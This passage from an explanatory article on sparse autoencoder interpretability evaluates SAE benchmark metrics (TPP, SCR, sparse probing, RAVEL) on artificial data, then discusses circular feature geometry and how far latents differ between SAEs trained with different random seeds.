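| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sparse probing and auto-interpretability can't detect a scrambled decoder because they don't use the decoder. The random SAE still scores 0.74 on probing, so a score in that range is weak evidence of learning. TPP and SCR detect severe damage, but the artificial test shows that they rank working SAEs poorly.

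### Why two metrics failed

TPP's simplest problem is its tiny score. Chanin ran each metric five times on another Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. With ten latents, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By his formula, a single comparison of two SAEs is reliable only if their scores differ by at least 3.93 standard deviations. That is 0.039, more than the average score. With 500 latents, the score is 0.345 and steadier.

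Another problem, besides noise, is that TPP tracked the MCC better on features without latents than on features that the SAEs should have learned. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to some mixing between the two groups of features, but this pattern changed when he altered the artificial data, so the cause remains uncertain.

SCR's failure is harder to excuse, because 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat the perfect oracle. The paper doesn't explain why, but a simple example suggests one possibility. Suppose a probe should detect feature T but has learned to rely on an unwanted feature S as well. It adds 1 point if T is active and 2 if S is active, and answers "yes" above 1.5 points. The experimenter removes some or all of S without retraining the probe:

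| Input | Correct answer | Nothing removed | Half of S removed | All of S removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | yes | 3, yes | 2, yes | 1, no |
| T only | yes | 1, no | 1, no | 1, no |
| S only | no | 2, yes | 1, no | 0, no |
| Neither | no | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Removing S completely doesn't help, because the probe's threshold is still set for inputs where S contributes. An SAE that removes only half of S scores better than one that isolates S perfectly.

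The negative correlation at 500 latents may have another cause. A perfect dictionary represents S with a single latent, so most of the other 499 that the test removes carry unrelated information, possibly including T. An SAE that spreads S over many latents would lose less unrelated information when the test removes 500 latents.

### Do the verdicts hold on real models?

A metric that fails on artificial data could still work on a language model, so for the audit Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at 28 points during training. TPP and SCR scores computed with 50 or more latents fell over training in all four SAEs. With ten latents, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs.

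Chanin treats a score that falls during training as a clear warning sign. This assumes that training makes an SAE better, which isn't guaranteed, because absorption and hedging both lower the loss while making the features worse. The falling scores are more convincing when combined with the results on artificial data. For TPP, Karvonen and colleagues also provide independent evidence. In their announcement of *SAEBench*, they report that SAEs on trained models generally scored significantly higher than SAEs on untrained ones, except on TPP. The results for TPP on artificial data therefore agree with two different tests on language models.

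The favourable result for sparse probing is less certain. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial data, in which the features had different frequencies or more variable strengths. When all features were half as common, the correlation between single-feature probing and the MCC disappeared among the trained SAEs. In the other two variants, probing scores for features outside the SAE also correlated with the MCC, at about 0.7. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these correlations are very imprecise. SCR's correlation is also very imprecise and ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the variants.

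Two important metrics, auto-interpretability and RAVEL, can't be tested on artificial vectors. Auto-interpretability requires text for a language model to describe, and RAVEL requires a real model whose answers the experimenter can change. Both metrics rose steadily during training, at least for the version of the RAVEL score that Chanin recommends, and varied little between repeated runs. This consistency doesn't show that they measure feature recovery.

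Even a valid metric may be too noisy for the comparisons researchers usually make. Chanin trained four slightly different designs of Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, three times each, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between the designs by clearly more than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction or the number of working latents, and one was a RAVEL score. The other two came from a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, which Chanin considers the most reliable metric he tested.

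### Features that aren't single directions

The artificial data is built on the assumption that every feature has one direction and a strength. The belief states described earlier are one exception to this. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported another: language models represent the days of the week and the months as points on circles. They also found evidence that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

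A circle needs two dimensions, and neither coordinate means much on its own. An SAE can represent the seven days of the week, arranged on a circle, with seven latents, one for each day. This dictionary is sparser than one with latents for the two coordinates, because each day activates only one latent. It reconstructs the days perfectly and its latents are easy to describe, but a list of the latents doesn't show that the days form a cycle, because that information is in the angles between their directions.

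If the variable can take any value around the circle, there is no single correct number of latents. Eight evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time, leave about 5.0 per cent of the squared length unexplained, and 16 leave 1.3 per cent. Adding latents always reduces this error a little, so an SAE may use them to divide one variable more finely instead of learning new variables.

Suppose such a variable is active on 10 per cent of inputs and its circle has a radius of 1. Going from eight latents to 16 lowers the average squared error by about 0.0037, or 0.00046 per extra latent. A latent for a separate feature of strength 1 lowers the error by the share of inputs on which that feature is active. The SAE therefore reduces its error more by using the extra latents on the circle than by using them for separate features that are each active on fewer than about one input in 2,000.

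In 2025, Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath studied this trade-off using a mathematical model of how SAEs allocate latents to feature manifolds, which are curved or multi-dimensional features. The model predicts that, under some conditions, an SAE will learn far fewer features than it has latents. Their discussion of whether real SAEs meet those conditions is tentative.

Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a different geometry in 2025. An attention head gives positive weights that add up to 1 to the vectors it reads, so its output is a weighted average of them. These averages lie inside a shape whose corners are among those vectors, and the summed outputs of several heads lie inside a more complex shape of the same kind. On this view, a concept may correspond to a corner or region of the shape instead of a direction along which its strength can grow without limit. Fel and colleagues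 developed the idea with DINO, a vision model, so their work is only indirect evidence about language models.

These possibilities support the premise that language models are harder than the artificial data, but they also change what counts as a failure. As with belief states, an SAE that covers a circle with 16 latents would have a poor MCC even if it described the circle accurately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to extend their benchmark to both kinds of geometry, but expect scoring SAEs on manifolds to be difficult. They also suggest building artificial datasets under competing hypotheses and comparing how SAEs train on each dataset with how they train on a language model. The hypothesis whose dataset gave the closest match would gain some support.

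### Different seeds, different features

Another assumption is that there is one correct dictionary to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

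SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Many of the unmatched latents still had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

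These results might mean only that a language model has more features than an SAE has latents, so each run finds a different selection. Paulo and Belrose's larger experiment rules out the simplest version of this explanation, in which every latent is equally likely to appear in any other run. If that chance were 42 per cent for every latent, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight other SAEs (0.58⁸), but about 35 per cent were. Some latents appear in almost every run, while others are nearly unique to one.

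The latents found in every run tended to be the most active, and the least active tended to appear in only one run, although there were exceptions. This pattern would occur if SAEs reliably find common features and a different subset of the many rare ones each time, but also if the rare latents were arbitrary.

The overlap in latents between SAEs depends on how researchers train them. Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found that smaller L1 SAEs shared more than 90 per cent of their latents.

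Different runs can agree on features that are wrong, though. Standard L1 SAEs had the lowest MCC of the five designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, and their runs may agree partly because the L1 penalty leads them all to similar wrong features.

Shared starting weights can also create false agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope SAE had started from the same random seed. Another group matched latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers of the same model, and some of those matches may come from the shared starting point.

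### Does a language model have one true list?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activation space, not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses. They point out that researchers can break latents into more specific parts, and that a feature in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. There may therefore be no natural point at which to stop dividing. Curved features strengthen this view, because one can divide a circle into any number of pieces.

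One argument for a true list of features is that the network's weights are fixed, so which changes in the activations affect later layers doesn't depend on the dictionary anyone fits to them. In OthelloGPT, changing the activations along the direction for one disc changes the predicted moves as the rules require, so a dictionary that can't express that change is missing something the network uses. The identifiability theorems also show that a sparse dictionary can be unique, but only under conditions that a language model may not meet.

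Seed dependence alone can't show whether a true list exists, because it also occurs when one does. In Song and colleagues' tests on artificial data, SAEs with spare latents recovered the true features well but still differed from run to run. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local optima where training can get stuck. This would happen with or without a true list. The effect of longer training suggests that better training might remove some of the disagreement.

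The two sides may also be talking about different lists, one of the variables a network uses and the other of the latents in a dictionary. Whether the network uses a given variable is a factual question that interventions can address. How finely to divide that variable into latents may have no single answer, because a dictionary with one latent for "weekday" and a dictionary with one for each day can both be accurate. Computing an MCC requires a fixed level of detail, which artificial data has by construction. Some faults don't depend on the level of detail. A latent that seems to detect words beginning with S but misses "short" will mislead anyone who relies on it, even if a language model has no single correct list of features.
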